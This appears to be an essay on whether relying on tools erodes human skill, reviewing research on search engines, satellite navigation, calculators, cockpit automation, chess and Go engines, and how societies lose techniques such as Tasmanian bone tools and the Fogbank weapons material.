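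Sparrow objected that the replication had shown people the same words repeatedly and had changed how a side task, memorizing six-digit numbers, was handled. The computer words were also out of date, because the original experiment dated from 2006 and used names such as Altavista and Netscape. In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, Hesselmann (2020) addressed these objections by using new German words and giving people a new number to memorize before each one. The effect still did not appear. The data from the 89 people in the analysis were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

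The saving experiment has done better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found the same loss of memory for saved material, but only in people who had first done a practice round showing that the computer really did save their work. Saving can also help people learn. In the three experiments in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021), people who saved one batch of material were then better at learning the next. In one of the experiments, saving also made people's memory for the saved material worse when it was verbal. People seem to make room for new learning by letting go of what they have saved, which is sensible if they don't need to remember it.

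Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with more than 30,000 participants, and found a moderate average effect. The average means little because the effect sizes ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. At 4.38, almost everybody in one group would outscore almost everybody in the other, which is hard to believe as an effect of looking things up. The pool also mixes different outcomes, including mental load, people's confidence in their own intelligence, and recordings of brain activity, and it leaves out unpublished studies. Gong and Yang also write that people who know more are less affected. That would be important if it held up, but their main table of moderators does not include how much people knew.

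### Satellite navigation

A driver following spoken directions doesn't need to notice landmarks or keep track of which way is north. In some experiments, people who travelled a route this way learned less about it than people who found their own way, but in others they learned as much or more. The more serious fear is that following directions for years weakens a person's general ability to navigate.

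Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, had spent using satellite navigation in their lives, then tested them in virtual mazes. One maze had twelve paths, shown in pairs, with mountains, trees and pyramids around it. One path in each pair led to a hidden object. Once the drivers had learned which, the paths reappeared in new pairs. Drivers who had memorized "go left when I see the pyramids" would now go wrong, while those who had learned where the objects lay in relation to the landmarks would still find them. Memory for where things lay in relation to landmarks depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also supports memory for events.

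Drivers who had used satellite navigation for more hours did somewhat worse. They relied less on spatial memory in the first test with the new pairs, and in a second maze they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations were around −0.2, so differences in GPS experience accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in these scores. Six of the eleven measures had no significant link with lifetime GPS use.

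About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more on three of the eleven measures. One of the three correlations was strong, at −0.68, but with so few people the plausible range was −0.91 to −0.10.

Nobody assigned these drivers to use satellite navigation, so poor navigators may have used it more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this by noting that heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse. But in their data, self-rated sense of direction was a poor measure of actual ability. It had no significant link with any score in the second maze, and in the first, people who rated themselves highly did worse when the paths were re-paired. A driver could have been a poor navigator without knowing it and relied on the device for that reason.

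*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found no link. Its 817 American participants played Sea Hero Quest, a phone game that earlier research had found to predict how well people find their way in real places. Players study a map, close it, and steer a boat to a series of points from memory. The researchers measured how far each person travelled, since good navigators take shorter routes. People who relied more on satellite navigation travelled no further than others, and the study was large enough to have a very good chance of detecting even a small effect. The finding does not quite contradict the Montreal result, because participants reported their reliance over the past month rather than their lifetime hours, and were tested on a map they had just seen, but it does make a large general loss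 of wayfinding ability unlikely.

Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies in 2024 and found the same split.

| Outcome | Average correlation with GPS use | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment (landmarks, directions, layout) | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding (choosing and following routes) | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

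Findings on how well people know an environment differed by type of study. All five studies that asked people how much they used satellite navigation found that heavier users knew less. Among the experiments that gave some people a device and compared them with others, two found that it helped, two found that it hurt, and two found no difference. If poor navigators tend to choose the device, the surveys would show a link even if the device had no effect. But most of the experiments tested learning a place on one occasion, so they can't rule out a slow decline over years. Miola and colleagues rated 69 percent of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

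### What makes a tool harmless

People can lose some knowledge of the particular sums, facts and streets they hand over to these tools, and researchers have not found a general loss of ability. Defenders of AI often cite this record, but whether it is a good precedent depends on why the harm was so limited. The most likely reasons are that schools still taught the basics first, the lost skill was narrow, the tool was reliable and always at hand, and people moved on to harder work.

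#### Teaching the basics first

The poor result for fourth-graders suggests that timing matters, and a later experiment tested this more directly. *Calculators okay in math class, if students know the facts first* (2008) reports that the psychologists Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had third-graders spend a class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out each answer and then checked it on a calculator, while others only read the answer off the calculator. On a later test with different problems, the children who already knew some of their multiplication facts did equally well either way. For those who knew few, the calculator caused a small case of never-skilling. They did worse if they had only read the answers, even though the children who did so had practised more problems and made fewer errors.

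The evidence on calculators is mixed. Stiff, a former president of the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, notes that when fourth graders took a national test without calculators, the lowest scores came from classes whose teachers reported never using calculators. Those classes may have differed in many other ways, and Stiff insists that technology should not replace basic understanding.

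The condition matters less for satellite navigation. Few schools taught wayfinding, yet the large study found no loss. Arithmetic is different because so much else builds on it. A pupil who needs a calculator to find seven times eight will struggle to see why a fraction cancels.

A school can teach essay writing by hand before allowing chatbots, as schools did with arithmetic and calculators. An AI tool can also teach the basics, which a calculator can't. But a calculator leaves the pupil to decide what to multiply by what, while a chatbot can answer a whole worksheet from a photograph. Pupils also have chatbots at home from their first week with a new subject, when homework is supposed to give them practice. Teachers agree that multiplication tables are basic, but they don't agree on the basics of writing or programming. A school would have to work out what those are before it could protect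 them.

#### Losing only a narrow skill

A calculator takes over arithmetic, but its users still do their own reading, planning and arguing. Satellite navigation takes over even less. In the Montreal study, the 13 drivers who came back after three years had not declined on average in tests of verbal memory, memory for shapes or reasoning, though the group was too small to prove much. When a tool takes over one small skill, its users still practise all the others, including those they need to notice when the tool is wrong.

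It is less clear that the loss from looking things up is narrow. Forgetting any one fact matters little, but people use what they know to make sense of new material. Storm raised this concern about search engines. Someone who has looked up every date in the French Revolution but remembers none of them will have trouble judging a new claim about its causes. No experiment has yet measured such a loss from search engines.

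General-purpose AI is likely to weaken a wider range of skills than calculators did, because it can summarize, calculate, write, program, plan and give advice, often within one conversation. The loss can still be narrow for people who use AI only for tasks at the edge of their work. An accountant who uses it to draft emails, for example, still does accounts. The loss could be broader for a student who uses the same chatbot for history, chemistry and French, because in all three it can take over working out what a question requires and whether an answer meets it. Pupils who relied on calculators for all their arithmetic still practised this in every other lesson.

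#### Reliability and access

People already take some account of reliability. In Schooler and Storm's experiments, participants let themselves forget saved material only after they had seen that saving worked. A calculator costs little, rarely breaks and gives the right answer to whatever the user types. The mistakes come from typing, and pupils can learn to catch them. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* suggests teaching pupils to estimate an answer before calculating it exactly. A pupil who expects about 600 will notice that 6,000 is wrong. Satellite navigation makes more mistakes than a calculator, but drivers usually discover them within the hour.

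Anyone with a phone can use AI almost anywhere, and most people who can use it today will probably have something better in five years. But unlike a calculator, which a pupil owns outright, AI depends on a company's servers, prices and decisions about what the model will do.

The reliability of AI is harder to assess. AI answers are now right most of the time on a very wide range of questions, and they keep improving. But a wrong answer usually reads as well as a correct one, and the user may not discover the error for months, if ever. A calculator user can catch mistakes with a rough estimate, but there is no simple equivalent for a legal argument or a diagnosis, where even a rough idea of the right answer takes a good deal of expertise. In some kinds of work a program can check the answer, as when software is run against a set of tests, and there the user's own skill matters less.

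Better reliability also doesn't remove the problem of lost skill. When a tool rarely fails, people practise less and are then less ready when it does. Automated flight is the standard example.

#### Moving on to harder work

The strongest argument for calculators was always that they would make time for better mathematics, and the results support it only in part. Pupils became better at problem solving in many studies, and Ellington's review found them better at choosing a method even when they were tested without a calculator. But the early review of 34 studies found almost no gain in understanding, and the later gains were largest where teachers had changed both lessons and tests to suit the calculator. Similarly, in the experiments on saved files, saving one batch of material helped people learn the next, a benefit that depended on their having more to learn.

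Drivers, by contrast, do not seem to have moved on to a harder form of navigation, and listen to podcasts instead. The large study found no loss of wayfinding in heavy users, so a tool can apparently be harmless even when people do nothing more demanding with the attention it frees. Moving on to harder tasks matters more when the tool takes over something people needed to practise.

People don't always use such help well when left to themselves. Florean and colleagues cite studies in which people set more reminders than they needed, and offloaded more on later tasks if an earlier one had allowed it.

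AI lets people move on to harder work far more than a calculator did. Someone who can't program can now build a working app, and a student can attempt a project that would once have needed a research assistant. If they have to make real decisions along the way, they may learn more than they would have from the exercises the AI replaced. But AI can also do much of the harder work. A pupil in 1985 who had finished with long division moved on to algebra word problems, which no pocket calculator could solve. A pupil who moves on today has a tool that can already do the next task, and probably the one after that. Schools can still set harder work and insist that pupils do it themselves, but they didn't have to insist when pupils had only calculators, which couldn't do that work.

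## What autopilots and game engines did to expert skill

Unlike calculators and satellite navigation, which took over small parts of people's work, autopilots and game engines can do most of what an expert does, often better. Airline pilots now spend most of a flight watching computers fly, and some of their skills seem to have suffered. Computers overtook the best chess and Go players years ago, yet professional Go players now make better moves than they did before.

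### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plant operators, with some examples from aircraft.

Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

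An operator needs practised manual skill to take over from an automatic system. Experienced operators bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the system may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something unusual has happened and the job demands more skill than normal.

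The operator also has to work out what is wrong. That takes knowledge of the plant, which is easy to recall only if the operator uses it often, and a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get this sense. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

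Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and people who supervise AI systems face a version of it.

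She recommended that operators practice, either by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators get the least practice on the systems that fail least often, so she concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

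Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. Researchers later tested parts of her argument on airline pilots.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The researchers wanted to separate skill with the hands and eyes, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from the thinking that goes with it.

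The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. While descending to the airport without either, the pilots strayed too far from an assigned speed 7 times out of 48, compared with 4 out of 48 on autopilot, but a difference that small could be chance.

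The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the older radio equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they should have broken off the landing, and three went below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot made no serious errors.

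Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Fault | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning |

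In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times before they solved the problem, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling faults in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others.

The researchers asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. When the flight management computer was on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate themselves, though some people may just concentrate less well at everything.

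Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen volunteers, and the copilot in the simulator, unlike a real one, was told not to point out mistakes. Each pilot was also tested only once, and nobody had measured their earlier skill. Deskilling is still the likely explanation, because all the pilots said they had trained thoroughly in the older kind of navigation. The pattern also matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months lost much more of their thinking skills than of their handling skills.

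### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had the kind of fault that Casner and colleagues later simulated. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10 a.m. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge.

The aircraft was flying level and needed only small corrections. The copilot at the controls made sharp movements and pulled the nose up, and within a minute the aircraft had climbed too high for its speed. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the copilot at the controls mostly kept it raised. The airspeed fault that had started the emergency cleared within about a minute. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected,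 killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators found that the copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew what to expect. Most of this is never-skilling, meaning that the pilots never learned the skill in the first place. Autopilots fly airliners at cruising height, so pilots had no routine chance to learn to do it by hand, and training did not give them one.

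The copilots' lack of skill was only part of the cause. The cockpit displayed no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct response seemed to trigger the warning. Other crews that lost their airspeed readings had also failed to use the procedure, and had come to no harm. Better training or clearer instruments might have saved the aircraft.

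### Rules on flying by hand

The investigators asked Europe's aviation regulator to require regular practice in flying by hand and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. In the safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began encouraging airlines to include manual flying in training and on normal flights. A second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), reports that the FAA had added manual exercises to required airline training. These include stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed, both of which the Air France crew had needed to do.

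Practice on passenger flights remained a recommendation. The 2017 alert advises airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allow. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Its list of systems that pilots might switch off includes the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director, but not the flight management computer. Pilots could follow this advice and still get no practice in the navigation that Casner's pilots found hardest. Later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), also covers how pilots should monitor and manage automated systems.

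It's not clear how much difference any of this has made. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional air safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. Without an earlier figure from the same airlines, we can't tell whether that is more than before. The FAA drew up a survey asking airlines what they had done in response to the 2017 alert, but the answers would not show how well their pilots can fly.

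Flying has become safer, even though pilots may be worse at navigating alone than their predecessors were. RASG-PA credits new cockpit technology with reducing the rate of fatal accidents.

### Chess and Go after the engines won

The best-documented case of experts improving after a machine overtook them comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a later program, KataGo, to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study compared the chance of winning after the professional's choice with the chance after KataGo's. If KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance of winning and the professional's gave 52 percent, the professional's move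 would score 97 out of 100.

The quality of professional Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. The analysis accounted for differences between players, so the arrival of stronger new players cannot easily explain the rise. Players also departed from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones. Afterward, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points, even though familiar moves also improved.

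Memorizing the computer's moves probably helped professional Go players improve, but they also seem to have become better judges of a position. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorization alone explained the improvement. When they removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, though by move 21 almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the computer's line also improved.

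The study has no comparison group of players without AI, so something else that changed around 2016 could have contributed. An earlier paper on the same question, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that professionals did not improve when AlphaGo won, but only once free programs let them see how an AI evaluated possible moves. The paper takes this as evidence that people need to see a machine's reasoning to learn from it. Another possible explanation is that few professionals had a strong program to practise with until then.

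Chess players benefited from computers long before the machines were superhuman. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the first home chess computers, which spread at different times in different places. The computers sold well in the West from the late 1970s, but a microchip shortage kept them out of the Soviet Union, according to *Mastering the Game* (2023), a podcast episode about the research. Records of more than 500,000 tournament games show that players who gained access to the computers improved, because they no longer needed to find a human partner. But the computers did not make typical human mistakes, so players who trained on them did not learn to exploit those mistakes.

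Today's chess engines also analyse finished games. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Analysing a lost game with an engine was associated with better play later, and analysing a won game with worse play. People analysed their wins far more often. Because they chose which games to analyse, the engine's feedback may not have caused all of the difference in later play.

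### When players can ask for the best move

A 2025 trial tested what happens when chess players can get the answer during a game. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of home training. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, as Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

Everyone played against an engine set to their own level. At important moments, the app told players that the position had a best move, let them look for it, and then showed them whether they had found it. This made the app a guided tutor, an AI tool that gives hints and holds back the answer. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers also gave one randomly chosen group a button that revealed the best move at any time. The button added an answer-giving assistant, which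 supplies full solutions on request.

Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without a button for on-demand AI help improved by 64 percent, while players with it improved by 30 percent. The group with the button had done better in the training games, so their scores there overstated how much they had learned, just as practice scores do for students who reread a passage. The gap was still there weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*.

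The players understood the drawback of asking for tips. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Even so, requests rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent of this group said no tips at all, the most popular answer. Stronger players overused tips as much as weaker ones. Players who already spent more hours a week on chess were harmed less, but not spared entirely.

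The harm came from asking for help with positions players could have solved with effort. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Players with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from less practice. Both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part, but those members were not randomly assigned. The trial gives good evidence that the form of the help matters, and weaker evidence on how AI training compares with no AI training.

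In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) asked tournament players to judge positions, then let them revise their answers after seeing another player's opinion. Weaker players tended to stick with their first answer even when the advice came from someone much better. These players had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the players with the button could ask for help before they had thought at all. Asking people to answer first may keep them making an effort, but it may also make some of them stubborn.

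### Why the players kept their skill

In ordinary tournaments, Go and chess players have to compete without engines. To enforce this, officials at important chess events search players for earpieces and other electronics. The international chess federation also estimates a player's strength from the moves, using a statistical method described in Oxera's *Computer move?*. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people in ordinary tournaments and in tournaments that allowed engines. With engines, the skills that win ordinary games became obsolete. If every tournament allowed engines, players would have much less reason to develop those skills.

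Pilots take tests in simulators too, but the French investigators found that the tests followed set scenarios, so pilots more or less knew which failures to expect. A chess opponent, by contrast, looks for whatever the player has not prepared for.

Players also find out quickly when they are wrong. A Go player often loses the game because of a bad move, and an engine can show afterwards which move it was. A pilot who has stopped following the route on the chart may not find out until the computer fails, because until then the computer keeps following the route correctly.

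Practice is also easy and safe for a chess player, who can face a difficult position every day and risk only a defeat. An airline cannot disable the instruments during a passenger flight to test the crew, and flying by hand adds to the crew's workload. People follow chess to see what a human can do, whereas passengers want to arrive safely, so a pilot's unassisted skill is a backup that the airline has to pay for and hopes not to need.

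Competition alone does not protect skill. The club players with the button also expected to face human opponents, but they needed to find moves for themselves in training as well. Go professionals are also unusual because their living depends on getting better at one game. Most work, including that of doctors who use AI, is closer to aviation, because the customer or patient cares about the result and nobody holds regular contests without the tool. Employers who want their staff to keep unassisted skills will have to set aside time to practice them.

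In 1983 Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Like those first operators, Casner's pilots had all learned to do the work by hand, in their case flying and navigating, and they had spent about a quarter of their flying hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results on hand-flying may not hold if airlines cut back on basic training. Pilots who start out in automated aircraft will have much less manual flying experience, and eventually their instructors will too.

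## How knowledge is kept or lost between generations

When an airline's last instructor with years of hand-flying experience retires, the skill survives if someone elsewhere can still teach it. A society loses a skill only when everyone who has it stops passing it on and nobody can relearn it from books, old objects or trial and error. This has happened even to people who badly needed the skill. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers wrote about the Torres Islands, in the far north of what is now Vanuatu, whose first inhabitants must have arrived in seagoing canoes. By his time the islanders had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. On the nearby Banks Islands, people had gone without canoes for a while and then slowly learned to build them again, though not as well as before.

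Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, uses Rivers's canoe example to support a mathematical model of how such losses happen. The model is influential but disputed, and its main example is Tasmania.

### Henrich's model

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards, while stone tools became slightly finer. Henrich wanted to explain why harder skills would fade while easier ones improved, without assuming that people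 had become less intelligent.

In the model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most learners fall short because complex skills are hard to work out by watching, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The most skilled learner then becomes the next generation's teacher.

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, illustrates this with archers. In his example, a grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40, and the best student becomes the next grandmaster. By his equation, about one student in 400 beats the grandmaster, so a class of 1,000 should contain two or three who do, and the best should score around 180. If the class shrinks to 10, the best should score only about 88. If that student trains ten more, the best of those should score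 about 25, so the skill is almost gone in two generations even though the students are as talented as before.

The equation for the change in average skill from one generation to the next is:

change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

N is the number of learners. α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher (120 points for the archers), β measures how widely the learners' results spread (20 points), and ε is a constant, about 0.577. The second part of the equation is how far the best of N learners stands above a typical one. Skill grows if this lead is bigger than α, the loss in copying, and shrinks if it is smaller.

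Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − ε). That is about 616 learners if α is seven times β, and about 1,674 if the skill is harder to copy and α is eight times β. The table shows the change in skill per generation for both cases, in units of β.

| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
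| 400 | −0.43 | −1.43 |
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excludes children and older people, then halves the number of adults because men and women did different work. This leaves 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. With 1,000 learners, people keep improving at the easier of two skills but lose the harder one, which Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania.

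Variety among learners helps preserve skills in this model. If they all make the same mistakes, β is small and hardly anyone improves on the teacher. If everybody learned from the same AI tool, their attempts might become more alike, which would speed up the loss. But the tool might also explain the skill better than a busy expert does, which would reduce α and slow the loss. We can't tell from the equation which effect would be larger.

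### The dispute over Tasmania

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read rejected the idea that the Tasmanians had lost anything they needed, arguing that their tools were good enough for their work. Skills take time to learn, and people may drop one when they change how they get their food.

Henrich replied that learners can't weigh the effort of learning to make a boomerang if nobody on the island makes one. He also compared the most complex food-getting tools of different hunter-gatherer peoples, allowing for temperature because people in colder places tend to have more elaborate tools. He found that Tasmania scored 7, compared with about 27 expected from its climate, and that no other group was as far from its expected score. In a rejoinder, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read did not dispute the mathematics but thought Henrich had relied on an invalid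 assumption in applying it to hunter-gatherers.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a broader criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They pointed out that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the most skilled person in the group. Their simulations show no link between population size and skill when everyone copies only a parent. They also objected that the model treats people's skill as fixed by what they copied, when people can make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more. And a group that gets worse at a hard skill need not give it up. For example, villagers whose nets now bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 may keep using nets.

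The most damaging point from Vaesen and colleagues is that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they gave up bone points, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are both harder to make. Henrich's longer list of losses includes things that Tasmanians may never have had. He concedes that they may never have fished, because the fish bones in the older deposits may have come from the stomachs of seals.

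Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that children learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is clearly better. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for this. If only some learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, skill changes more slowly, though the number of learners needed to keep it stays the same. But that version of the equation assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy a parent. If they lost as much as they do when copying anyone else, a population would need far more learners to keep a skill. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian case for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it.

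The wider evidence is mixed too. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation for the complexity of a people's tools. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not. Henrich and colleagues object that several of these studies used census figures, when the theory is about how many people share information. A small band that often meets its neighbours belongs to a large pool of learners. The evidence for the theory is stronger among farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 such groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard, the lead author, was one of the theory's critics in 2016.

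Laboratory results conflict as well. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive rounds only when people saw one predecessor's work, possibly because several designs were too many to keep in mind.

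The reasoning behind Henrich's model holds up better than the Tasmanian example. Even Krist Vaesen's earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found the same general pattern after replacing Henrich's assumption about how skill is distributed with an ordinary bell curve, though the risk of loss was somewhat lower. A hard skill is at risk when copying is imperfect and only a few people are learning it, but contact with outsiders reduces that risk. In a simulation described in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, groups that exchanged ideas over long distances could keep complex techniques even when their numbers were low.

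Most of the skills that people worry about losing to AI have a very large number of learners. Hundreds of millions of people learn to write and calculate, for example, and they can learn from books and recordings as well as from each other. Average ability could well fall, but the skills are very unlikely to disappear. The model is more worrying for skills that few people learn. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* makes this point with its own model, in which dividing a population into specialists may let it know more in total but also makes it more likely to lose some of what it knows. An industrial country with hundreds of millions of people may have only a few dozen who can do a particular job.

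### Lost techniques in literate societies

The United States lost the ability to make one of the materials in its nuclear weapons. The material is code-named Fogbank, and its composition is secret. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and later shut down and dismantled the production line. In 2000 the government began a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank.

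By then, the US nuclear security agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to run it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The country had lost part of the written record and most of the tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside experts.

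The agency knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks, so it planned to build the new plant early, practise on a small pilot plant that had survived, and look for an easier substitute. The new plant opened about a year late, and work at the pilot plant stopped for a time when the money went to other weapons. The agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again, even though an earlier refurbishment had already taught it that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

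In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. The first refurbished warhead, due that September, came a year late. The problems cost $69 million, of which GAO attributes $22 million to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping an idle assembly plant and its technicians ready.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, explains that staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records and built a modern plant to run it. The new Fogbank was purer than the old, and it didn't work as intended because the warhead depended on an impurity in the original. The engineers had to change the process to put the impurity back. The original workers may never have known that the impurity mattered. If so, they couldn't have passed that on even with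 perfect notes and a long handover, and only running the old process unchanged would have kept the impurity in.

The country recovered the technique for making Fogbank in about eight years by combining surviving records with experiments. GAO blamed much of the delay on poor management, so we can't attribute all of it to lost knowledge. The agency responsible for production, in answers posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, described the difficulties as normal for restarting complex production and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The weapons laboratories now take the problem seriously. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to knowledge, including mentoring and deliberately passing on what manuals leave out.

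Britain's Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy while still issuing what it thought was the cure. In 1795 it began giving crews lemon juice, and scurvy, which had killed huge numbers of sailors, almost vanished from its ships. Nobody knew that the juice worked because it contained vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to limes from British colonies in the Caribbean. Limes are just as sour, so they seemed just as good, but the juice that reached the sailors had much less vitamin C.

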